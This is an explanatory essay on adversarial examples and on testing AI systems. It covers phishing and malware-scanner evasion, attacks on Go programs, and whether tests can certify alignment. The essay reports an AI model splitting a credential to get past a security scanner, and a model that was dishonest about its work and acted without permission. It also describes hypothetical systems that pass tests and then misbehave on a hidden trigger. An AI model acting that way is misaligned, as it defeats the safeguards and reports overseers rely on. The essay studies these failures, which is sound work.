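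But Evtimov and colleagues also found that many of the weaknesses were in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, so making each model more accurate would not have fixed them.

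## Incident records and surveys of practitioners

Researchers themselves made every altered sign, printed turtle and patterned umbrella used in the field tests. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) looked for similar attacks by other people in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that stemmed from an adversarial example or from an attack that used gradients.

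The idea for the paper came from a July 2022 seminar where several people from industry told academic researchers that "real attackers guess". Its six authors, who came from universities and companies including Meta and Norton, examined three cases from practice.

### Phishing pages that confused a detector

A phishing page imitates a known company's website to collect passwords or card numbers. A security company gave Apruzzese and colleagues data from a deep-learning detector that it uses to find such pages. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages. Most of these were simply unlike anything in its training data. The researchers took 100 evasive pages and tried to work out what each attacker had done. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, reproduce the counts. These were the most common tricks,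 and some pages used more than one:

| Apparent trick | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurry logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| A different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |

All of these changes are visible, and anyone with an image editor could make them without knowing that a neural network will examine the page. Apruzzese and colleagues note that attackers have known about such techniques for decades.

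However, this sample is most likely to miss the most skilful attackers. According to *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023), a commercial detector of this kind calculates how confident it is that a page imitates a known brand. It treats the page as phishing if the confidence is high and as harmless if it is low, and queues anything in between for staff to check. The 9,000 pages came from that queue, so they exclude any attack good enough to push the confidence down to "harmless". Yuan and colleagues add that only the attackers could confirm which tricks they had intended.

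The second case was Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers. The upper layers block attacks that rely on large numbers of attempts, and few events reach the deep-learning models at the bottom. The system also delays its response, which deprives a spammer of the feedback that Graham-Cumming needed to attack his own filter.

The third was a 2021 contest in which teams altered phishing pages to get past a detector they could not inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied on what they already knew about phishing. Academic papers usually measure an attack's efficiency by its number of queries, which would rank the slowest team as the most efficient. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences held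 from 2019 to 2021. They found three that gave a cost in money and none that counted people's time.

### Attackers who need not hide a change

In a 2018 paper on threat models, Justin Gilmer and others asked who would need an imperceptible perturbation. Evtimov and colleagues summarise the paper as concluding that no realistic scenario requires one and that a less sophisticated attack would work in many scenarios. They came to the same view after attacking deployed products.

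A real attacker will stay within a perturbation budget only if exceeding it has some drawback. A malicious file has to run on the victim's computer, but nobody looks at its bytes, so changing a thousand of them may be no worse for the attacker than changing ten. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it or take it down instead of altering it slightly.

A phishing page has to fool a person, but the victim has no original beside it for comparison. To test how much this matters, Yuan and colleagues had 470 people in the United States judge 15 screenshots each. Half saw ordinary phishing pages among genuine ones, and the other half saw pages that had evaded a detector. Pages with small images added at the bottom, a visible password or an entirely new background were about as deceptive as ordinary phishing pages, but pages with added typing errors were easier to spot. A new background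 changes far more pixels than a typing error does, so the size of a change was a poor guide to whether people noticed it.

In one study, participants who knew they were looking for fakes recognised real evasive phishing pages more easily than ordinary ones. Draganovic and colleagues did not tell their 126 participants that their study was about phishing, and some of the real evasive pages deceived nearly all of them.

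The objection also applies to defences. A network with high robust accuracy for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value is not guaranteed to withstand a blurred logo, which changes pixel values by far more than that.

### What outsiders can reach

Incident databases do not record how many systems an attacker could access. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry, between April and July 2023. They recruited participants through personal contacts, social media and online communities, and about half had models in production. The survey covered six kinds of attack, including tampering with training data and copying a model, and compared the access each attack requires with the access outsiders have.

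For evasion, the category that includes adversarial examples, 4.1% of participants (about 11 people) gave outsiders enough access for a white-box attack. The share rose to 34.6% for black-box attacks. The number of queries that a system allows also matters:

| Queries allowed | Share of participants | Surveyed black-box attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
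| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| No limit | 15.6% | |
| No answer | 19.1% | |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly study a middle range of query limits that is rare in practice. The gap between research and practice is smaller than this suggests, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on any system that allows more, and such systems make up another 24% of the sample.

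These figures measure the opportunity for attack. An earlier survey by Grosse and others did record evasion in practice, but "evasion" includes rewording a spam message as well as adding an invisible perturbation.

Grosse and colleagues put the margin of error at about 6 percentage points, which would be right for a random sample. But their respondents were English-speaking volunteers, and over three quarters of the respondents' companies had headquarters in Europe or North America. Respondents could also report only the routes into a system that they knew about, so the true exposure may be higher.

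### Eight supposedly real attacks

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, reviewed cases that others had presented as real-world attacks. Most came from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. They dropped cases without further documentation and cases that involved only human effort, then added some well-known papers. That left eight:

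| Target | Who was behind it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance antivirus software | Security researchers | They added text from the product's list of safe software to malware |
| Proofpoint spam filter | Security researchers | They built a copy of the filter from data it left in e-mails, and attacked the copy |
| Face recognition | Academics | They wore a hat with a printed pattern |
| Voice identification | Academics | They played a sound while someone spoke |
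| Translation service | Academics | They copied the model by querying it |
| Face-recognition company | No known attacker | A badly configured server exposed training data and code |
| Chinese tax office | Criminals | They used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a face check, and took $77 million |
| Google search | Microsoft, according to Google | Google accused Bing of copying its results, which Microsoft denied |

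The tax fraud is the only clear crime in the list. The criminals gave the system a convincing fake of the right person, not an input with a small perturbation. Raff and colleagues suggest that the office could have registered people in person and given them cryptographic keys. The antivirus case is a rediscovery of Lowd and Meek's attack on spam filters, and one of the few cases where Raff and colleagues think a robust model was needed.

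Their more general argument is a break-even calculation like the earlier one for CIFAR-10 networks. If all errors are equally bad and 1% of inputs are attacks, making a model with 95% accuracy robust is worthwhile only if it lowers that accuracy by less than 0.95 points. Adversarially trained networks usually lose far more.

Raff and colleagues recognise that costs can be very unequal, but they assign attack rates and costs to different situations by their own judgement. They put the probability of white-box evasion near zero because an attacker with that much access usually has an easier option. For example, someone able to alter a medical scan undetected could more easily alter the patient's record.

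For most companies, they recommend cheaper measures, such as requiring a credit card or a security key before anyone can use a model, retraining it regularly so that old attacks stop working, and having people check a random sample of its answers. They make exceptions for governments, banks and suppliers whose models are used inside other companies' products. They expect adversarial attacks to eventually become the easiest option for attackers if companies improve only their ordinary security.

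### Thirteen bytes and Gmail's malware scanner

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) showed that a gradient attack was practical against Magika, a widely used neural network that identifies a file's type. Gmail uses Magika to help send each attachment to a suitable malware scanner. Magika examines at most 1,536 bytes of a file, taken from the beginning, middle and end. If it mistakes a malicious PDF for another type of file, the attachment may go to a scanner not designed for PDFs.

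Google had published Magika and was using the same weights in Gmail, so an outsider could carry out a white-box attack. Nasr and colleagues used the gradient to find the bytes that most affected the output, tried different values for them, kept the best change and repeated. They altered only bytes the file doesn't need, such as those in comments. Across seven common file types, changing 13 bytes was enough to make Magika misclassify 90% of files, and with more changes the attack always succeeded.

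The 90% figure applies to Magika alone. The demonstration on Gmail used a malicious PDF that popular antivirus scanners had missed. The researchers also had to remove ".pdf" from the file's name, because with that extension Gmail appeared to send it to the PDF scanner regardless of how Magika classified it. Gmail then delivered the file to a second account they controlled.

Adversarial training, one possible remedy, lowered Magika's accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97% when the training used 10-byte changes, and to below 90% when it used 15-byte changes. Google instead gave Gmail a private version of Magika that first scrambles the bytes with one round of a standard cipher, using a secret key. Against this version, an attacker who had trained 512 substitute models succeeded only 20% of the time, even with 50 changed bytes.

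The cipher accounts for only part of the fall from 90% to 20%, because the second attacker also lacked the network's weights. Keeping the weights secret by itself reduced the success rate with 10 changed bytes from 90% to 35% for an attacker with a single substitute model, although training more substitutes reversed most of that reduction. An attacker also need not stop at 50 bytes, since most common binary formats have room for more than 1,000 altered bytes near the start of the file. Nasr and colleagues say that an attacker with full access to the new version could still succeed. They aimed to make the attack harder so that Magika would no longer be the weakest part of the system.

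This was authorised research, and no malware went to anyone else. In the same paper, Nasr and colleagues write that there are very few cases of real adversaries using gradients to harm a production system. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) still calls white-box access to network intrusion detection software "highly unrealistic", because outsiders can neither inspect nor query it.

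### Undetected attacks and the limits of testing

An attack that works may leave no record. *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails* (Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, 2025) analyses phishing messages that passed every security layer at five companies over ten months. The messages could be studied only because recipients recognised and reported them. A message that also fooled its recipient would be missing from the data, and so would an attack that a company preferred to keep quiet. An investigator who has the altered file may still be unable to tell whether its maker used gradients or guessed. Apruzzese and colleagues call for forensic methods that could settle this, and concede that real attackers may compute gradients but "we cannot prove it (yet)".

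The evidence that attackers use simple methods does not have this weakness, because it comes from observed attacks. An attacker who can get a page past a detector by blurring a logo has little reason to try anything more sophisticated. It is therefore reasonable to believe that gradient attacks are uncommon, but not that they never happen.

Whether imperceptible perturbations are a common security threat depends on what criminals want, know and find easiest, but whether they reveal a limit of testing depends on the classifier and its test set. Szegedy and colleagues demonstrated that limit with no attacker involved, and a network's errors lie just as close to its test images even if criminals prefer to use blurred logos. Raff and colleagues, who advise most companies against robust models, likewise argue that the research would matter scientifically even if no real attack ever occurred, because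 it bears on what models learn.

The limits of test accuracy can affect engineering decisions. Gmail, for example, adopted Magika because it identified many important file types more accurately than the older tools. Magika's developers had warned that they had not designed it to withstand attacks, but its 99% accuracy on ordinary files did not reveal that a dozen bytes could change its answer.

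## Worst-case tests of Go programs and language models

KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent that beat KataGo in 97% of games, even though that opponent lost to a human beginner. High average performance can therefore hide failures in highly skilled game-playing programs as well as in classifiers.

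### Training an opponent for KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The Go program KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, a search procedure uses the network to look ahead. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines.

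Wang and colleagues could run KataGo's network on any position, but their method did not use its weights or gradients. The opponent they trained had to beat KataGo with legal moves. It started as a random network, played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Because a random network loses every game against a strong program, training began against an early, weak version of KataGo. As the opponent's win rate rose, it faced stronger versions and then KataGo with more search.

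The first opponent won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, then passed too, ending the game while KataGo was behind on points. These wins are weak evidence of bad play because they depend on the scoring rules for computer Go. Human players would normally agree to remove the opponent's stranded stones before counting. When Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the opponent lost all 1,000 test games.

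When the researchers repeated the training against the patched program, they got a different attack. The new opponent gets KataGo to build a ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Won by the opponent |
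|---|---|---|
| None (patched) | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits (patched) | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits (unpatched) | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits (unpatched) | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits (unpatched) | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million, it needs more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The last two figures are uncertain by 10 points or more either way, but more search clearly helped without solving the problem. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, each from the last point at which it could still have won. Given a billion visits, it still chose a losing move in all five.

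### Beginners and experts against the same programs

The opponent that beats KataGo plays Go badly. A Go novice on the team beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. It played more than 2,300 games on a public server and ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice's level. KataGo beats professionals, and almost any professional would beat this opponent, so it must be exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo rather than playing better Go.

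Another member of the team, a Go expert, learned the attack from the game records and used it without a computer's help. The expert won 14 of 15 games against the server's strongest program, which was based on KataGo. The expert also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, a big enough advantage for a human professional to beat practically anyone.

A person can copy the attack because it is a general plan rather than an exact sequence of moves. The player sets up a small group for the program to surround, encircles the resulting ring, and completes the capture before the program defends. The player must also hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game, so the expert's success does not show that a weak player could do the same. Defending is much easier, and Wang and colleagues judged that a player with only a few months' experience might find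 the moves that save the ring.

Other programs had the weakness too. Without further training, the computer opponent won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman Go programs. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs.

### Three attempts to remove the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began using positions that contained such rings as the starting point for a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%. By May 2023, the original opponent won none of 50 games against a KataGo network that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent further, and it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

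*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest opponent and training a new opponent against the improved KataGo. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which does not rely on small local filters. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks might judge whether a group is safe by a local rule that fails for large rings.

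| Defence | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 version | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, last opponent in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, separately trained opponent | 512 | 81% |
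| Nine rounds | The same opponent | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Each of the first two defences worked against the attacks used to train it. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier opponents, but it still lost to attacks that used rings of a slightly different size or with different stones inside. To a human player, these differences are subtle and the new versions are no harder to defend against. As with the image defences that failed against adaptive attacks, success against a known attack did not reliably predict success against the next one.

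The defences did make attacks require more computing. The separately trained opponent's win rate levelled off at 4% against a program using 4,096 visits, after 1,401 days of computing on one graphics processor. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. In their nine rounds, however, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them.

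The transformer result counts against the idea that convolutional networks are the cause. The transformer program plays at about the level of top human players, which is weaker than KataGo, and the researchers do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem. The remaining possible causes are training by self-play, in which a program plays only opponents that share its blind spots, and deep learning in general.

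### Why Go is a telling case

Let *W*(*f*, π) be the probability that program *f* beats opponent π. A program's ordinary record estimates its average over the opponents *P* that it usually meets, while its worst case is the minimum over all possible opponents:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim P}\big[W(f,\pi)\big]\qquad\qquad \min_{\pi} W(f,\pi)$$

A Go program's win rate against ordinary opponents corresponds to clean accuracy, and its worst-case win rate corresponds to robust accuracy. One opponent wins 97.3% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, so KataGo's worst-case win rate at that setting is at most 2.7%, however well it does against everyone else.

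Several of the disputes about images do not arise in Go. Nobody has to judge whether a change is visible or an altered picture still shows a bus, because every move is legal and the rules determine who won. Robustness also need not conflict with ordinary strength, since no opponent can exploit a player that always makes the best move. Because self-play resembles adversarial training, Wang and colleagues had some reason to expect KataGo to be unusually hard to exploit.

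KataGo's mistake is surprising because a novice can avoid it and because finding the attack took only 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Some losing line of play was to be expected, since no program plays Go perfectly. As far as the researchers know, the enthusiasts and professionals who had used the program since 2019 had not exploited this weakness. Rings of this kind are very rare in normal games, so even a long record of ordinary play would contain little evidence about them. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and the rates in the table should not be applied to other systems.

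### Easy questions that models must answer every time

Deliberate search also finds failures in language models that ordinary evaluation misses. But a language model can be unreliable even without an attacker, partly because it usually generates text with some randomness. It may answer a question correctly once and incorrectly the next time, whereas an ordinary image classifier always gives the same answer for the same image.

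*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting objects in a picture. The questions form 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on each of four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

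The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but on average they passed only 85.8% of families. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on families. The weakest model passed 18.6% of families.

If *p*<sub>ij</sub> is the probability that a model correctly answers question *j* of family *i*, and attempts are independent, the two scores are

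$$\text{single-try accuracy}=\underset{i,j}{\mathrm{mean}}\;p_{ij}\qquad\qquad \text{family score}=\underset{i}{\mathrm{mean}}\;\prod_{j=1}^{4}p_{ij}^{\,4}$$

If a model has a 90% chance of answering each question in a family correctly, that family contributes 0.90 to the first score but only 0.19 to the second. A model with a 97% chance on every question would pass 61% of families. The best models passed many more than that, so their errors must be concentrated in relatively few families.

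The family score is stricter than average accuracy because one wrong answer cancels 15 correct ones. It is still far from a worst-case measure such as robust accuracy, because it covers only four questions chosen before the test and a few random attempts at each. A high score shows that failures are uncommon among such questions, but a search could still find one.

Kelly and colleagues did conduct a limited search for questions that models fail. They kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four tries. This resembles a transfer attack, because it tests newer models on questions that older ones failed. The error rates therefore probably overstate how often the models fail on everyday questions of this kind, and they don't show how often a search aimed at the newest models would succeed.

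All five leading models solved every family at least once in four tries. Kelly and colleagues attribute the difference between that 100% and the family score to unreliability rather than inability. This seems mostly right, although a model that has miscounted can sometimes guess a small number correctly.

Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 316 of the 544 questions (58%) include an image, and that mistakes in reading an image made up 73% of wrong answers. The models would probably have scored higher on a set with a larger share of text questions.

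Calling the questions "easy" makes the comparison with people seem clearer than it is. At least three of four human raters answered each original question correctly, but Faisal reports their average accuracy as 90.8%, below the best models' single-try scores. That figure also comes from single attempts, so it is not comparable with the family score. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), people who saw everyday reasoning questions again after answering them incorrectly were also only moderately consistent. *CogGym* (2026) found that one model's repeated answers to a question varied much less than different people's answers, but it did not compare them with one person's repeated answers.

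Small error rates matter most when a model has to complete many steps. If each step succeeds 97% of the time, errors are independent and nothing corrects them, the chance of completing 23 steps is just under one half. Benchmark scores can also be a poor guide to performance in a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead the group's index of AI capabilities, met its standard for an employee. The test covered ordinary work and did not repeat questions or search for failures.

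### Which inputs count as close

Go programs, like image classifiers, perform worse on inputs found by searching for failures than on sampled inputs. But Go has no equivalent of the small, precisely defined neighbourhood around an image. Keeping pixel changes within a small limit almost never changes the right answer, so a computer can search that neighbourhood for failures without a person judging each altered image.

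The rules of Go determine who wins, but not which move is best in a given position. Nobody can calculate the exact worst case, because the game has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. Tseng and colleagues propose three tests of robustness: whether a program avoids losing blunders that a human would not make, how much computing it takes to train an opponent that beats it, and whether extra search lets it overcome its weaknesses. The first test depends on a comparison with human play, and the second is limited by the best attack found so far.

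Questions with similar wording can have different answers. One of the published exam questions asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture do *not* have steam rising from them, and deleting "not" changes the answer. Someone therefore has to decide which variants belong in a family and how each should be answered. Many requests to a language model have no single right answer. A model that always answers the four questions in a family correctly may fail on a fifth, and researchers have not agreed on a set of questions over which to calculate its worst case.

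## What the discovery implies about certifying alignment by testing

An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its developers or users intend, including in situations nobody tested. Classifiers that fail right next to their test images give an obvious reason to doubt that tests can establish this. The argument has four steps:

1. A test covers a sample of the situations that a system may meet.
2. A trained system can fail systematically in situations that no sample contains.
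3. Alignment concerns those situations too.
4. Passing tests therefore cannot certify that a system is aligned.

Goodfellow and Papernot hold that testing, by definition, cannot find every input that a model gets wrong. This is true of any system with too many possible inputs to try, including language models. OpenAI likewise accepts in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that test conditions will never perfectly match actual use.

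The experiments on image classifiers and Go programs support the claim about systematic failure, since one change to an image could fool several networks and a Go expert could win repeatedly with the same plan.

Whether alignment concerns untested situations depends partly on how it is defined. If a system counts as aligned when it usually does what its users intend, testers can measure alignment with an ordinary sample. The stricter definition, which includes untested situations, matters if a single failure could cause irreversible harm.

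Whether the conclusion follows also depends on what "certify" means. It could mean proving that a system never misbehaves, or giving good reason to believe it misbehaves less than once in a stated number of uses.

### What 10,000 tests without a failure can show

Tests give a lower bound on the number of failures, but a security guarantee needs an upper bound. Goodfellow and Papernot quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who said that testing shows "the presence, not the absence of bugs".

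They also mention an important exception. If tests and later inputs come from the same distribution, statistics can give an upper bound on the failure rate. Suppose a language model completes 10,000 independent tests without misbehaving. If it misbehaves with probability *p* on each use, the chance of such a result is (1 − *p*)<sup>10,000</sup>. The largest *p* that still leaves a 5% chance satisfies

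$$(1-p)^{10{,}000}=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx 0.0003$$

With 95% confidence, the model misbehaves in at most 0.03% of uses. This bound is much tighter than the 1.4-percentage-point margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which must hold for every possible error rate.

But a failure rate of 0.03% over a billion uses would mean 300,000 failures. The true number may be zero, and the test gives no reason to expect 300,000, but it cannot rule out that many. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a billion with the same confidence would take about three billion tests without a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) notes that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day.

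Evan Hubinger does a similar calculation in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a 2019 post based on research at OpenAI with guidance from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. Suppose that every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely before testing. A system that then behaves acceptably in *m* tests will misbehave at least once in the next *n* uses with probability

$$\frac{n}{m+n+1}$$

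After 10,000 successful tests, the probability of at least one failure is about 1% over the next 100 uses, 50% over the next 10,000 and 99.999% over the next billion. The starting assumption is pessimistic for a carefully built system, because it gives no extra weight to very low failure rates. Still, Hubinger reasonably concludes that the result is reassuring only if there are many more tests than uses, which is hard to arrange.

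### Worst-case guarantees

Christiano and Hubinger want a guarantee that a system will behave "acceptably" in every situation it may meet, but they don't require it to perform well in all of them. Christiano defines "acceptable" by two conditions: a system that always behaves acceptably and does well on average must be good enough, and requiring acceptable behaviour must not make a hard task much harder. An honest mistake counts as acceptable, and so does failing to do anything interesting.

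Hubinger explains that rewarding acceptable behaviour during training may not be enough, because it gives an average-case guarantee that no longer holds if later situations differ from those in training. A system that plans ahead could also learn an objective that merely coincides with the intended one during training. In a new situation, it might still plan competently but pursue the wrong objective.

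Salvatore and colleagues call adversarial examples a "warmup problem" for alignment. They warn that ensuring good behaviour across the enormous space of possible images and texts may be even harder than achieving robust perception, which researchers have failed to do in more than a decade.

The size of that space is weak evidence by itself, since a short program can correctly sort any list of numbers even though there are infinitely many lists. Acceptable behaviour may also be easier to achieve than correct classification, because a system that is unsure can stop or ask a person, whereas most of the classifiers had to choose a label. But a system that always stops is useless, as were the small networks that withstood every attack by giving all images the same label.

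*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), published by the research organisation FAR.AI, relies more on experiments. It notes that superhuman game programs and language models both proved highly vulnerable, although safety researchers had often assumed that robustness would come naturally with greater capability. Worst-case robustness may therefore continue to lag behind average performance.

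### Differences between images and alignment

The failures discovered in 2013 appeared only when an algorithm searched for them. Random noise of the same size had little effect, and incident records contain hardly any gradient-based attacks. One could therefore argue that a system without determined attackers will almost never encounter worst-case inputs.

This is a good reason not to use robust accuracy to predict everyday performance. It is less reassuring for systems that carry out tasks on their own, because they can search for weaknesses themselves. OpenAI describes failures that its existing evaluations had missed, which occurred during limited internal use of a model built to work for long periods. In one case, a security scanner blocked the model from using an access credential. The model split the credential into two pieces and reassembled it later, and wrote that it was doing so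 to get past the scanner. It found this weakness while trying to complete its task, without anyone having set out to attack the scanner.

Training can have a similar effect. If developers reward a model for outputs that a second model rates highly, training favours any output that gets a high rating, including those the second model overrates.

Another difference is that the 2013 experiments provide no direct evidence that a trained system will pursue an unintended objective. An image classifier returns a label and does not plan anything. By Christiano's standard, a system can make mistakes and still be aligned, so it could be aligned even if an adversarial example makes it label a bus an ostrich.

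The later work on features is a closer parallel. Networks' test scores depended partly on the faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied. The networks' designers had not intended this and could not tell it from the scores. An unintended objective could go unnoticed in the same way, although an objective is much more complex than a pattern in a picture.

It also matters whether people can tolerate and correct a failure. Hubinger finds that much better guarantees are possible when harm requires several failures. Suppose that a model fails in 0.03% of uses and causes serious harm only if it fails three times in a row. If the failures are independent, a billion uses would include, on average, about 300,000 failures but only about 0.03 runs of three.

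Adversarial examples are a reason to doubt that safeguards fail independently. Someone who finds an input that fools a classifier can reuse it, and every copy of that classifier will make the same mistake. Three copies of a model that check each other's work could all fail on one input. A calculation that assumes independent failures is more credible when the safeguards are of different kinds and someone can intervene between one failure and the next.

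### Searches and forecasts

Besides scoring a model on held-out examples, developers can search for inputs that make it misbehave, as the auditors of image defences did. Such a search can find failures too rare to matter in practice, as Jones and colleagues point out. It can also miss important ones by trying the wrong kind of input or stopping too early.

Jones and colleagues forecast rare behaviours from ordinary samples. Because a language model's answers vary, a query that gave a safe answer in one test may still have a small chance of producing a dangerous one. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability, and it gives them information about the risk even when a test contains no failures.

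Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that, for large *n*, it often roughly follows

$$-\log Q(n)=C\,n^{-k}$$

where *C* and *k* are constants that they estimate from the ten most dangerous queries in the test. For example, suppose that *Q* is 10⁻⁸ for one query in 100 and 10⁻⁶ for one in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, or by a factor of 0.75. If it shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase, *Q* will be about 10⁻⁴·⁵ for one query in 10,000 and 10⁻³·⁴ for one in 100,000. For one query in a billion, the elicitation probability would be nearly 9%.

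The method was tested on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When it used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% underestimated the risk.

They also used another model to help write 100,000 sets of standing instructions for a model, such as those for a health assistant. They then asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying its weights elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by an average of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average error rose to 0.14 in tests where none of the instructions had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, which are the cases where developers most need a forecast.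 Jones and colleagues caution that answers to such questions may not reflect what a model does in open-ended work.

Such forecasts make much better use of a test than counting failures does, but they still assume that inputs in testing and later use come from the same distribution. The experiments increased the number of queries at most a thousandfold, so a forecast for a billion queries would go well beyond them. The experiments also didn't include attackers who adapt to the model.

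### Systems that could recognise a test

Testing a more capable system for alignment is harder in one respect than adversarial examples suggest, because the system might detect signs that it is in a test and behave differently outside it. An image classifier gives the same answer to the same picture whether or not the picture is part of a test.

Hubinger describes a system that appears aligned during training but has a different objective. It could wait for a condition that is easy to check but hard for a tester to produce. Christiano's example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose two prime factors nobody was known to have found when Hubinger wrote. Checking two proposed factors takes one multiplication. Testers could not trigger a system that misbehaved only when its input contained the right factors, but that input might appear later if someone published them. The condition could also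 be a future date.

The methods that exposed the image classifiers would not find such a condition. The 2013 search needed a gradient to follow, but a system that misbehaves only when given the right factors need not respond at all to factors that are nearly right. Forecasting from samples would also fail, because none of the sampled queries would show a raised probability of misbehaviour.

Even a system that cannot distinguish tests from use could misbehave at random. Suppose it behaves acceptably with probability *p* each time, and its objective requires it to pass *m* tests and then misbehave at least once in *n* uses. The chance of both is

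$$p^m(1-p^n)$$

which is largest when *pⁿ* equals *m*/(*m* + *n*). With 10,000 tests and a billion uses, the system would misbehave about 12 times in the billion uses, and the tests would catch it only about once in 8,700 attempts.

Systems that can influence their own test results are hypothetical, and adversarial examples provide no evidence that they exist. If a system could influence its results, though, those results would be much less informative.

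Developers could restore the statistical guarantee by making tests indistinguishable from actual use, but Hubinger doubts that this is easy, because any detectable difference could be enough for a model to behave differently. They could instead check a random sample of actual use. That would give a valid estimate for the period they checked, but the failures they found would already have happened.

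Hubinger's proposal depends on inspecting the system's internals. A tester who cannot produce a damaging input may still be able to describe one, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then estimates how likely the system is to receive such an input and how likely it would be to misbehave if it did. If these probabilities are 1% and 50%, the risk of misbehavior from such inputs is 0.5%.

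The overseer has to estimate the second probability without running the system on such an input, which requires tools for understanding the system's internal workings. Hubinger acknowledges that much depends on how well those tools withstand attempts to deceive them. Inspection could reveal failures that no input-output test would find, but the overseer would need separate evidence that the inspection is reliable.

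### A shelved model and safety cases

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra shows that alignment tests can still decide whether a model is released. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported in the Wall Street Journal on 28 September that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that the company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

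A finite test can justify such a decision because examples of misbehaviour are enough to reject a model, and these failures were common enough to appear in a sample. If the model had passed, the result would have shown only that the tests found no more misbehaviour than OpenAI was willing to accept.
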